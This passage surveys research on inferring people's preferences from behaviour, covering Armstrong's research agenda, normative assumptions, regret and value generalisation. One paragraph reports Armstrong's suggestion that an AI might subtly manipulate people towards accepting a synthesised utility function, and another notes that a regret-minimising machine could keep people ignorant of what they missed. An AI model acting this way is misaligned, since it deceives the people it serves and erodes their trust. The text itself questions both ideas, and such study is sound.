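A task with a known reward can reveal a person's errors. Suppose the student also enters an essay competition with the same odds, and the observer knows that a finished entry is worth 10 to the student. The student again works half days. If the student believes that half days give a probability q of finishing, then 2 + 10q must be more than 9, so q is above 0.7. The true probability is 0.3, so the observer has found an error without guessing which bias caused it.

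The observer can now apply this to the paper, whose value w is unknown. Someone who knew the true odds would work half days only if w were below 3.3. With q = 0.8, half days look better for any w below 20, and with q = 0.9 they look better for every w. After calibration, the observer can no longer conclude that the student cares little about the paper, but still doesn't know how much the student cares. To learn that, the observer would need to see choices with other stakes or other odds.

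Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this approach with real people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew the goal, so they could look for the game physics under which the players' actions made the most sense. The players had acted as if the game were slower and its gravity weaker than they really were. An assistant then used the inferred physics to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

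A single known task would not have been enough. If the observer sees only attempts to reach one target, any behaviour can be explained by supposing that the player believes every action leads there. This explanation is the counterpart, for beliefs, of a planner that ignores the reward function. Reddy and colleagues ruled it out by using nine landing sites. In a simulated maze, they also tried to learn a person's beliefs and rewards together, without knowing any of the rewards. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, and they link the weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They tested reward inference only in simulation. The Lunar Lander assistant required an estimate of where the player was trying to go next, but not of how much the player valued anything.

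Known rewards can also be used to correct a reversed sign. In one of Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot arm reached for the mirror image of its goal. An observer who took this behaviour at face value would infer the wrong goal every time, but a network trained on examples with known goals learned to reverse it. Random errors did more damage than consistent ones, because an observer who knows what a consistent error is can undo it. But the method needs a lot of data. In a harder task, where the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, it moved the object 78 percent of the distance on average after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward labels each, compared with 2 percent after training on 80 tasks with 100 labels each.

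Calibration helps only if people make the same errors in the new tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning people's errors, including Reddy and colleagues', assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. If a player got used to the lander's gravity, the calibration would be out of date. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relaxes this assumption for people who teach a robot by demonstration, who may neglect some features of a task until the robot draws attention to them. The method uses separate rationality parameters for demonstrations given before and after this guidance, but the same reward function for both. The researchers chose the parameter values using simulated feedback.

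### Errors that reveal more than perfect choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people who make certain errors can reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational people do, provided that the observer knows what the errors are. Someone who prefers cake and always chooses optimally takes cake every day, however slight the preference. A Boltzmann chooser takes cake more often the stronger the preference is, so the observer can infer its strength from how often they choose cake.

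Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward function:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They prove that there are cases in which rational behaviour reveals nothing and some irrational behaviour identifies the reward function exactly. In a simulated driving test, the observer had to choose among four reward functions, an initial uncertainty of log 4, or about 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four reward functions, and the uncertainty stayed at 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. This reduced the uncertainty to 0.69, as if two of the four possibilities were left.

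They repeated the comparison with eight kinds of error in small random environments. For seven of them, behavior with some degree of the error was more informative than perfectly rational behavior. The exception was an error based on prospect theory, in which the person misjudges the size of gains and losses.

These results assume that the observer already has the right planner, so the theorem still applies. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

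The model of error did not have to be exact, though. An observer who assumed the right kind of error but the wrong degree often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who confused a steep discount with a fixed planning horizon, which are both forms of short-sightedness. If this carries over to people, a rough account of their main errors would be useful.

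### Models learned from real people

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because there is no independent record of a real person's reward function to check the inferred one against. Most studies with real people avoid this problem by assigning the participants a goal.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Even with the goal known, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Part of the trouble is that it treats each choice as a fresh draw. If a commuter takes the longer of two routes four days in a row, the model still expects the shorter one on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the formula to whole policies,

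P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of following π. Someone who has taken the longer route for four days probably has a policy of taking it. This model predicted players almost as well as one trained by imitation on far more data, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to later work, but the student's case suggests what might change. Under the ordinary formula, every paper handled with half days multiplies the odds in favour of the false reward function by 38. If the student instead picks a single policy for all papers, either full days or half days, and J is the average reward per paper, the first paper still gives odds of 38 to 1 in favour of the false reward function. Later papers don't change those odds, because they only repeat a choice already made.

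In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) went on to build an assistant that used a learned model of the human. Players in the building game Minecraft saw a blueprint of a house, and the assistant had to infer from their actions which of more than 10^400 possible structures it showed. The researchers compared several models of the player, some trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

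| Model of the player | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner similar to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41 |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75 |
| Real players | – | 80 |

The planner built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted them well, but its small mistakes accumulated, so it built too slowly. The combined model looked ahead for actions that would bring the house closer to the blueprint, while favouring those that a person would be likely to take. An assistant trained with this model reduced the number of actions that real players needed. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. For chatbots, Laidlaw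 and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to play a person with a given task. In Minecraft, however, they knew the form of the reward, one point for each correct block, and had chosen the goal themselves. The experiment shows that a learned model of behaviour can help an assistant find out which house someone is building, but it didn't test goals that people set for themselves.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (November 2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They cite the theorem as the reason they need an assumption about planning, and they assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, which varies with the situation. Their model predicted 65 percent of actions correctly on the road and 72 percent on the highway,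 compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard IRL method. Plain imitation did better than both, at 69 and 79 percent.

Shah and colleagues' results show why better prediction is weak evidence of better rewards. The new planning assumption seems to have changed the inferred rewards only modestly. Their average correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, and the correlation between repeated runs of the new method was only slightly higher, at 0.80 and 0.87. Nobody knows which method's rewards are closer to what the participants wanted.

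Kim, Jeong and colleagues looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. More anxious participants varied their planning depth less, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for their game scores. A stronger correlation would support the model's account of how people plan, but it would not show that the inferred rewards were right, because the questionnaires measured anxiety and impulsivity rather than what participants wanted from the task.

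## Stating normative assumptions and using people's judgements about their own preferences

Nobody could check the rewards inferred for the people in the road-crossing and driving tests. In daily life, though, we constantly judge what other people want and when they make mistakes, and we often agree. Most people who saw the student miss several deadlines would conclude that the student misjudges time rather than enjoys missing deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann see this agreement as a way forward. Since we can't derive such judgements from behaviour alone, people who agree on them must already share assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The task is then to write these assumptions down and give them to the machine.

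### What a normative assumption looks like

One of Armstrong's examples of a normative assumption is that people are at least weakly rational. This excludes the anti-greedy pair, which describes someone who always does what they least want. Another is that people often overlook options they have never seen, which keeps an observer from concluding that a driver who doesn't know about a shortcut dislikes it. A normative assumption can also be a single labelled case, such as "the anchoring in this scenario is a bias", from which the machine has to generalise.

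The methods in the previous sections also rest on normative assumptions, such as a positive β or a declared limit on how much someone loses through their errors. Stating an assumption lets other people dispute it, though it doesn't make it true. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, similarly argues that in preference learning generally, designers can't avoid value choices and can only decide whether to make them consciously. For example, a system that sometimes overrides stated preferences needs a rule for when to do so.

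Shared assumptions don't settle every case. Most people would call anchoring on a random number a mistake, but observers disagree about whether a family that goes into debt for a wedding is making one. A machine that has to advise the family must either adopt one of these views or remain uncertain.

### How far a few labelled examples would go

In 2020 Armstrong asked how many normative assumptions a machine would need. Suppose researchers label some examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and a program generalises from them to form its own three categories.

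In his optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough because they let the program learn from other sources. Psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels contain a great deal about what people want and how they go wrong. Without labels, the program can treat a psychology paper only as more behaviour, a record of somebody typing words. Once it has a rough idea of what a bias is, it can start to use the paper as information about biases. One labelled case of the student's planning fallacy might then lead it to the research on planning, and from there to the same error in builders and commuters.

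In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for this to work. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, as the earlier wine example suggests, and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on the mechanisms of disgust. Labels for one bias would then be little help in identifying the next. Researchers could correct the program's mistakes one by one, but it would still make mistakes wherever they hadn't supplied labels. It might learn from the student that working half days is an error, and then keep urging someone who simply likes free afternoons to work longer.

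A more intelligent program would still face the pessimistic scenario. Armstrong compares the problem to training an image classifier with too few labels for the ambiguous pictures, where no amount of computing power can determine which answer the labellers had in mind. People easily distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, perhaps because the brain has machinery for interpreting other people. A program could use that machinery if it could find it, but finding it might be as hard as finding the preferences.

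Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario is true. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) holds that people can now convey their actual preferences to a computer, which would favour the optimistic scenario. But success in familiar cases is weak evidence for that scenario, because the pessimistic one predicts failure beyond the labelled cases.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggested that comparing what people do with what they approve of could reduce the number of labels needed. People discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two may indicate a bias. This would help with the smoker who wishes to quit, but not with the student, who also approves of half days when asked a month ahead, because the same false belief affects both the action and the approval.

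### What access to a mind's structure adds

A machine might also use information about how the person's mind works. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent would do in any situation. With white-box access, the observer can also follow the agent's algorithm step by step, but its parts are not labelled. With structured white-box access, each part has a label such as "beliefs" or "preferences".

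The theorem concerns only black-box access. White-box access can reveal more, but the observer still has to assign the labels, as with the button-pressing machine. Suppose an algorithm has two modules that receive observations and pass their results to a third, which selects the action. An observer could call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round. The observer could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules merely pass information along and the action selector does everything else. This division is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler to describe than a sensible one.

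Further assumptions rule out such labellings. For example, if preferences change more slowly than beliefs, the module that every observation alters should probably not be labelled "preferences". Armstrong hopes to build up a concept of preference so rich that only something we would clearly call a preference fits it.

One commenter doubted that this would take so many assumptions. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, the easiest way to describe the change in their play is that each now wants the puck in the other net. Separating goals from skills makes the description shorter, so a program that looks for short descriptions might find the separation on its own. Armstrong replied that people find this division natural because they already have a theory of mind, and that experiments would have to show whether a program without one would find it. The example favours the commenter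 in one respect, because the teams' goals change while their skills stay the same, and we can rarely compare a person's behaviour so cleanly.

Another commenter asked what would happen if no part of the algorithm corresponded to preferences, and "preferences" were only a description useful to onlookers. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. The labels then depend partly on the interpreter's purpose.

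Even with a correct label, an observer must still work out what an internal symbol refers to, which is the symbol-grounding problem. To read the thought "I wish I was rich" in a brain, the observer must find what stands for "I", for "rich" and for the wish. Armstrong proposes an empirical test, in which an internal variable stands for something in the world if knowing the variable helps to predict that thing. For example, a pattern of brain activity that rises and falls with a person's bank balance might stand for "rich".

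The same pattern may also track large houses and expensive clothes. This hardly matters in ordinary life, where the three usually go together, but it matters if a machine can supply one without the others. The test can also overfit, because with billions of neurons to choose from, someone could construct a contrived combination that happens to track almost anything. The test needs a rule about which combinations are eligible, and behaviour doesn't determine that rule either.

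### The 2019 research agenda

Armstrong had already based a proposal on internal structure in his 2019 research agenda, version 0.9. Its central assumption is that people's preferences reside in their mental models. As he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people may lie about what they want, but they usually know they are lying because their words differ from their mental models. He presents the central assumption as a normative one that we choose to make, since no fact about nature requires us to call those models preferences. The procedure has four main steps.

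1. Collect partial preferences. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as going to a film with a friend or without one. Everything outside this small mental picture stays fixed. Each partial preference has a weight, which expresses how strongly the person holds it.

2. Generalise and normalise. Group similar partial preferences, extend them to situations the person has never considered, and put them on a common scale. Give less weight to judgements about extreme situations.

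3. Apply meta-preferences. A smoker's wish not to want cigarettes reduces the weight of the desire for them. A weak meta-preference need not defeat a strong preference, so a vague wish to be more disciplined would not cancel someone's love for a friend.

4. Combine the results into one utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world and of the person.

Nobody has all their partial preferences in mind at once, so the first step includes answers the person would give if asked. Long questioning can create new preferences, so Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that leave the person close to their normal state of mind.

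By default, the last step adds up preferences about the world. Identity preferences, which concern the kind of person one is, are more fragile, so the last step combines them with a smoother rule that avoids losing too much of any one preference. A person's meta-preferences can override these defaults.

The procedure corrects mistaken beliefs but leaves values alone. If someone wants to date a certain person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the procedure records a wish for happiness and respect, and an AI would steer them elsewhere if the expectation were false. In the student's case, it should record a preference for finishing the paper and a weaker one for free time, and leave out the belief that half days are enough. This works only if the questions concern outcomes, because the student would favour half days if asked to choose between half days and full days.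 Bigotry, by contrast, stays in a bigot's utility function unless the bigot has meta-preferences against it.

Armstrong acknowledges that human preferences are not a utility function, but he wants to represent them with one because it is more stable than other ways of representing goals, which may drift in directions nobody chose. He also rejects reflective equilibrium, the ideal of revising one's preferences and principles until they agree. Someone indifferent to everything is already in equilibrium, so a push towards consistency can remove things that people value. His own synthesis is messier so that it can preserve more of the person's original preferences.

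### A worked example: the sorting robot

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an invented robot that takes red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") from a conveyor belt and puts them in bins. The robot answers questions about where each object should go, with these average weights:

| Comparison | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
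| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

The answers are inconsistent. For rubes, the steps from the wrong bin to the floor and from the floor to the right bin add up to 24, but the direct comparison gives 20.

Armstrong first thought of adding all the preferences together. *Toy model piece #5* shows why this fails. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, each with a weight of 1, the sum puts A above C by 1. Adding the direct preference for A over C, also with a weight of 1, raises the difference to 2, although that preference was already implied. The replacement rule chooses the utility function U that minimises

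Σ w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²,

where the sum runs over the comparisons and w is the weight of each. The weight appears twice because it represents both how far apart the two outcomes should be and how much it matters to get this right. Armstrong thinks that the two usually go together in people, though they need not in other agents.

For rubes, set the floor at 0. By symmetry, the right bin is worth v and the wrong bin −v, so the rule minimises

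20(20 − 2v)² + 24(12 − v)².

The minimum is at v = 10.46, between the 10 that the first comparison implies and the 12 that the other two imply. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60.

The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This moves every weight by 1 towards its counterpart, so 20 becomes 19 and 17 becomes 18. Running the rule again gives 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 or more would have made the two results equal.

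A second meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should count. The robot also preferred rubes on the floor to rubes on the belt (weight 2) and disliked objects moving along the belt and out of the room (weight 1), and both of these weights drop to zero. This removes an odd result. The robot had never compared a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else, so the rule gave the two groups the same average value. That made a blegg at the start of the belt worth +2, though nothing the robot had said supported this.

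The tidier utility function also removes a reason for caution. Suppose that strange objects start to arrive, some of them alive or glowing, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot with only the bin preferences gains nothing by pressing the button, since it can ignore the objects. A cautious robot that also had the belt preferences would have a reason to press it, because some of the objects might count as rubes that it was letting out of the room.

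It is also unclear what the robot should do with purple cubes and purple eggs. It could ignore them, or treat a purple cube as partly a rube and a purple egg as partly a blegg. It could also put purple cubes in one spare bin and purple eggs in the other, as intermediate categories between rubes and bleggs. Each option extends the robot's existing preferences, but nothing it has said determines which one to choose.

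Armstrong invented the robot because he found no existing machine-learning agent with suitably contradictory preferences. Its partial preferences and their weights are given, so the example illustrates how to synthesize preferences but not how to find them in a brain. Finding them comes first, and Armstrong calls it the most important part.

### Whether there is anything to get right

One commenter on the agenda argued that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only relative to some way of modelling them. On this view, once we have chosen a procedure and a model, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI could check its answer. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was why he writes of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. In his view, theories that say a unique correct function exists offer no effective way to find it, so it would be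 dangerous to rely on its existence.

Armstrong's agenda accepts the theorem's conclusion that behaviour does not determine the reward function, and uses a stated procedure to choose one. The drawback is that two teams with different defaults could produce different utility functions for the same person, and no further fact about the person would show which was better. Armstrong hopes these differences won't matter much.

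He still thinks some results would plainly be wrong, such as an AI abolishing all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Nearly everyone has preferences against total loneliness, so a synthesis of all a person's preferences should reject this outcome. This argument applies to outcomes that people would recognise as disasters, but it helps less with a moderate misreading of someone's priorities.

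The person might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that people would almost inevitably answer "no!" to an AI that announced "this is what you really prefer", even if they had no complaint about the content. He suggests involving people in constructing the function, and adds that if it is safe enough, we might even want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards accepting it. Another commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Such manipulation also fits poorly with the rest of the agenda, which deliberately excludes preferences created by leading questions.

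More recent evidence suggests that people sometimes endorse a machine's account of their preferences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz (2026) reports that participants in head-to-head comparisons preferred the written preference profiles that a new method inferred for them, and judged its predictions more accurate. But people can also endorse an account that repeats their own errors about what they want. The student, for example, might well accept a profile that said "prefers a relaxed approach to deadlines".

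### Meta-preferences also need interpreting

A person's judgements about their own preferences are evidence of the same kind as their other judgements. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want to smoke" may be sincere or may be repeating what doctors like to hear. An observer who sees only the statement must assume something about how such statements relate to wishes, so the theorem also applies to preferences about preferences (meta-preferences). Armstrong avoids this in principle by locating meta-preferences in mental models too, but that brings back the problems of labelling and grounding.

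The sorting robot also gives slightly different weights when the question is worded differently. Armstrong averages the answers and adds a third meta-preference that reduces the weight of comparisons on which the answers vary most. Together, the three meta-preferences lower the value of correctly sorting rubes to 9 and bleggs to 8.40. Averaging removes random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. A comment on *Full toy model for preference learning* gives the example of people who can't use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and who don't know this about themselves. The commenter wanted a model that could learn about such faults from other data.

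A person's stated preferences can also depend on when they are asked. In another version of the example, two robots share the room. When asked in advance, the first robot says it cares equally about its own sorting and its partner's. When asked halfway through, it says it cares only about its own until it has caught up. The synthesis can follow either answer. If the robot has a meta-preference for following the later answer but wrongly predicts what that answer will be, the procedure corrects the prediction. If it has no such meta-preference, the procedure uses the designers' default.

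Some meta-preferences refer to themselves or to each other in a circle, such as a simple rule that all simple rules should count for less. Armstrong avoids most circles by letting each meta-preference affect only the preferences below it, and lists the rest as unsolved. *New year, new research agenda post* describes a later project that puts more weight on people's higher-order judgements. The project aims to model humans in a way that also reflects how they want to be modelled.

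### Whether preferences are the right target

Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only their being underdefined a really hard problem. Suppose voters elect a leader who then starts to govern as an authoritarian. Citizens may have firm views about resisting tyranny and about tolerating election results, but the new situation has features of both. They have no preference about it yet, so no method can find one. Armstrong concludes that we should avoid futures in which our moral categories break down.

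We can't always hold "everything else fixed". *Toy model piece #4* considers population size in an idyllic village, in a civilisation confined to Earth and in one spread across the stars. The village might hold thousands of people, while the others could hold vastly more. We can't give the village a star-spanning population without changing the rest of the village, so a preference about population size has no single meaning across all three.

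A commenter on the agenda raised a similar difficulty about valuing positive conscious experience. He had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having such an experience, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and conceded that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all".

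*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and challenges the assumption that AI systems should aim at people's preferences. It argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. "Courageous", for example, both describes an act and praises it, whereas a preference only ranks one option above another. It also argues that a utility function does not account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale.

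*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines this last point with two others. Spizzirri takes up Hume's is–ought problem and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. He adds his own point that a capable AI changes the world in which people formed their concepts. For example, users may consent to something only because an assistant has cultivated their trust, and a rule that requires "consent" doesn't settle whether this is enough. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for each problem undermine those for the others.

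The sorting robot illustrates what incommensurability would mean for Armstrong's procedure. The robot had never compared bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, but the rule put them on a common scale by giving both groups the same average. It would do the same with loyalty and justice for a person who had never weighed one against the other. Armstrong's general answer is to use the person's own mental exchange rates wherever they exist, but if Berlin is right, some pairs of values have no such rate.

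This is a good reason to doubt that any utility function is a complete record of someone's values, but a weaker reason to give up building one, because an assistant has to act and every action settles the conflict somehow. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. He objects to specifications that stop changing, and this objection applies to Armstrong's utility function, which represents a person's preferences at or around one moment. Spizzirri favours systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, and says whether anyone can build them is an open question. Their designers would still need some way to tell good changes of values from bad ones, which would also be a normative assumption.

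### From partial preferences to value generalisation

In 2019 Armstrong gave his agenda at least a 10 percent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would help other methods. Sympathetic readers questioned how much of it needed to be built by hand. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* compares its view to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-designed ones. Another reader pointed out that recognising cats is also instinctive and hard to spell out, yet general learning methods do it better than programs designed for the task. Armstrong was willing to believe that such methods could learn to read human minds from the right data, but he did not think they would solve the problem of underdefined values.

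That problem became the focus of his later work. By the time of his 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he had moved from Oxford to the company Aligned AI and was working on how a machine could extend a concept beyond the situations in which it learned it. In 2026 he began seeking collaborators and funding for a programme on "value generalisation", and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out a practical plan for it. The programme aims to enable an AI to extend a few values and norms as well as a person would, whereas his earlier agenda tried to construct a person's whole utility function.

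The theoretical part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* starts from the premise that nobody can define human values formally for all possible futures. "Prevent human suffering" is clear enough in ordinary cases, but it is unclear how it applies to an imperfect computer copy of a person or a mixture of human and machine. Armstrong argues that an AI pursuing a fixed definition will tend to seek out unusual cases where the definition doesn't match our intentions, because it can often score highest there.

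*Value generalisation 2* divides the ability into three parts: noticing that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters, picking out the relevant concepts, and weighing them. Armstrong thinks that language models are already good at weighing but weak at the other two. He tested Claude 5 Fable with an altered version of the story in which Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. In Armstrong's version, Diogenes grips a small, pale fellow and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model recognised the allusion and advised that a chicken would make the point better, but it did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

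One prompt is little evidence of a general weakness, and the model tested can't see the chicken. A commenter made a similar point, and Armstrong answered that descriptions of a scene will always fail somewhere. He also says that the programme doesn't depend on current models being unable to work out our values. If they are becoming able to, he considers the work more urgent, because they may still pursue other values.

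The programme still faces the difficulty that the theorem identified. Armstrong notes that an AI can test its model of the physical world against the world, but has no such ground truth for values. When a reader asked how anyone could verify that an AI had generalised correctly, he replied that a good theory would let us test, and partly prove, that the AI generalised at least as well as any human. That standard assumes that we can tell which human generalisations are good. He has not published the full method, so other researchers can't yet run the test.

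## Using what people say

An AI has no record of people's values to check its conclusions against, but people constantly talk about what they want and where they went wrong, and it can listen. A reader of the exchange between Armstrong and Kokotajlo based an objection to the theorem on this. Armstrong and Mindermann look for planner–reward pairs that fit a person's policy. The reader argued that a pair should also fit everything else we have observed, including people who sit watching television and say "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Someone who says this is separating what they want from their failure to act on it, which conflicts with an account in which they want nothing.

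On this view, the theorem would still hold for a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But an alien from our own universe could tell us what it valued, and we could use what we know about how it evolved. The reader thought that a preference for simplicity might then be enough, at least in familiar situations.

Armstrong replied that making such a claim is itself an action, and asked how we could tell whether the claim was true. In the theorem, speech is part of the policy. Suppose the student misses a deadline and says "I wish I had started earlier". The indifferent planner produces that sentence as part of its routine, and the greedy pair's reward function assigns 1 to saying it, so both pairs predict the sentence exactly. The pairs conflict only with the sentence's meaning, and this conflict is evidence against them only if the observer assumes that the student is sincere and well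 informed.

The reader's proposal therefore adds an assumption that we can't infer from behaviour. Nearly everybody makes this assumption, though, and even a weak version of it rules out many possible accounts of a person's values.

### What an assumption about regret identifies

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong tries out a small assumption of this kind, that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. After getting the sword they say they are happy with it, and after getting the iPhone they say they are unhappy. The reward function has four parts:

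- α is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone;
- β is how much they value saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift;
- γ is an addition to β if they got the sword;
- δ is an addition to β if they got the iPhone.

Armstrong allows only two planners, one fully rational and one that always does the opposite of what the person wants. For the rational planner, the observed remarks imply that β + γ is at least zero and β + δ is at most zero. For the anti-rational planner, both inequalities are reversed. None of these conditions involves α, because the person had no influence over which gift arrived. The remarks alone therefore leave four kinds of explanation.

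| What the person wants | Planner | Fits the remarks | Fits the assumption about regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sword, and to tell the truth | Rational | Yes | Yes |
| The sword, and to lie about it | Anti-rational | Yes | Yes |
| The iPhone, and to lie about it | Rational | Yes | No |
| The iPhone, and to tell the truth | Anti-rational | Yes | No |

The assumption settles which gift the person prefers, which is enough to choose the next present. It doesn't show whether the person is rational, because it still allows the anti-rational candidate, in which the person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but tells the truth by mistake.

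More observations can help with that if the person can influence which gift arrives. Someone who tries to get the sword and then praises it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and then praises it looks anti-rational. A planner could also be mixed, competent at getting gifts and perverse in talking about them, or the other way round. Mixed planners are more complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against them. If people consistently pursue what they say they want, the simplest account left is that they are rational. Simplicity can help here because the assumption about regret has already fixed the sign of α, so it doesn't have to choose between a pair and its negation, which it could not do.

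Suppose the student learns the true odds after missing the deadline and says "half days were a mistake". If this is accurate, full days were worth more than half days. With a paper worth w and free time worth 2, that means 0.9w > 2 + 0.3w, so w is above 3.3. An observer who took the original choice as optimal would conclude that w was below 3.3. The student's remark reverses that conclusion, though the observer still can't tell how far above 3.3 w is.

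Regret about an outcome is weaker evidence of a mistake than regret about a decision. A student who works full days still misses one deadline in ten and may be just as sorry, without having made any mistake.

Armstrong calls his own assumption only "kinda" right. People speak differently about the present in private than to the beloved but formal relative who has just given it to them. If regret is accurate only in some contexts, the designer needs to describe which ones, and a long list of exceptions removes the advantage of a simple assumption. One reader imagined a person who regrets every choice, whose regret would reveal nothing. Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret in a given situation was likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of it in the brain and body. He also warns that a machine relying on this assumption alone might simply minimise regret, which it could presumably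 do by keeping people ignorant of what they had missed.

### Asking people about everything else

If regret is informative, other statements should be too. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong considers collecting many statements about values and letting a program learn from them. Since people lie and deceive themselves, the program would also need examples of unreliable statements, labelled as such. But the labels are human statements as well. If someone says "I am not racist" and then "that was true", the second claim is also open to doubt. If other people do the labelling, their own biases affect how they judge the speaker's. Armstrong thinks the resulting definition of human values would have some use, but would probably fail horribly in unusual cases.

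His later essay *Using lying to detect human values* (2018) looks for a way out of this circle. An AI could learn to detect lies about matters of fact, where someone can check the truth, and then apply the same skill to statements about values. This assumes that the two kinds of lying look alike. Armstrong expects them to because people carry a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts, so lying about them should produce the same grimaces and hesitations.

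Like calibration on tasks with known rewards, the idea applies something learned where the answer is known to cases where it isn't. But it catches only deliberate lies. A reader objected that most people who claim values they don't live by are sincere. The student who says "I work best under pressure" would pass the test. Another reader pointed out that a sincere statement may be uninformative. "I value animals" is compatible with almost any behaviour, while "I value animals more than economic growth" rules some out.

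Armstrong and Mindermann had a further reason not to rely on people's own assessments. They cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people say about their values. They also describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If an observer asked one of these people which of their choices was a mistake, the answer would be different before and after the argument.

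### Surveys of expectations

Economists long avoided such questions by relying on choices and assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued for asking people instead. A survey question such as "What is the percent chance that you will lose your job in the next year?" gives a number that economists can use directly in a model of choice.

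Suppose the student says that half days give an 80 percent chance of finishing and full days 90 percent, and then works half days. Given these beliefs, half days are better only if 2 + 0.8w > 0.9w, which means w is below 20. Under rational expectations, the limit was 3.3. The survey answers prevent the false conclusion that the student hardly cares about the paper, but w could still be anywhere below 20.

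A second choice narrows the range for w. For a harder paper of the same value, the student puts the chances at 50 percent with half days and 90 percent with full days, and works full days. This requires 0.9w > 2 + 0.5w, so w is above 5. The two answers and the two choices place w between 5 and 20, without any assumption about the planning fallacy.

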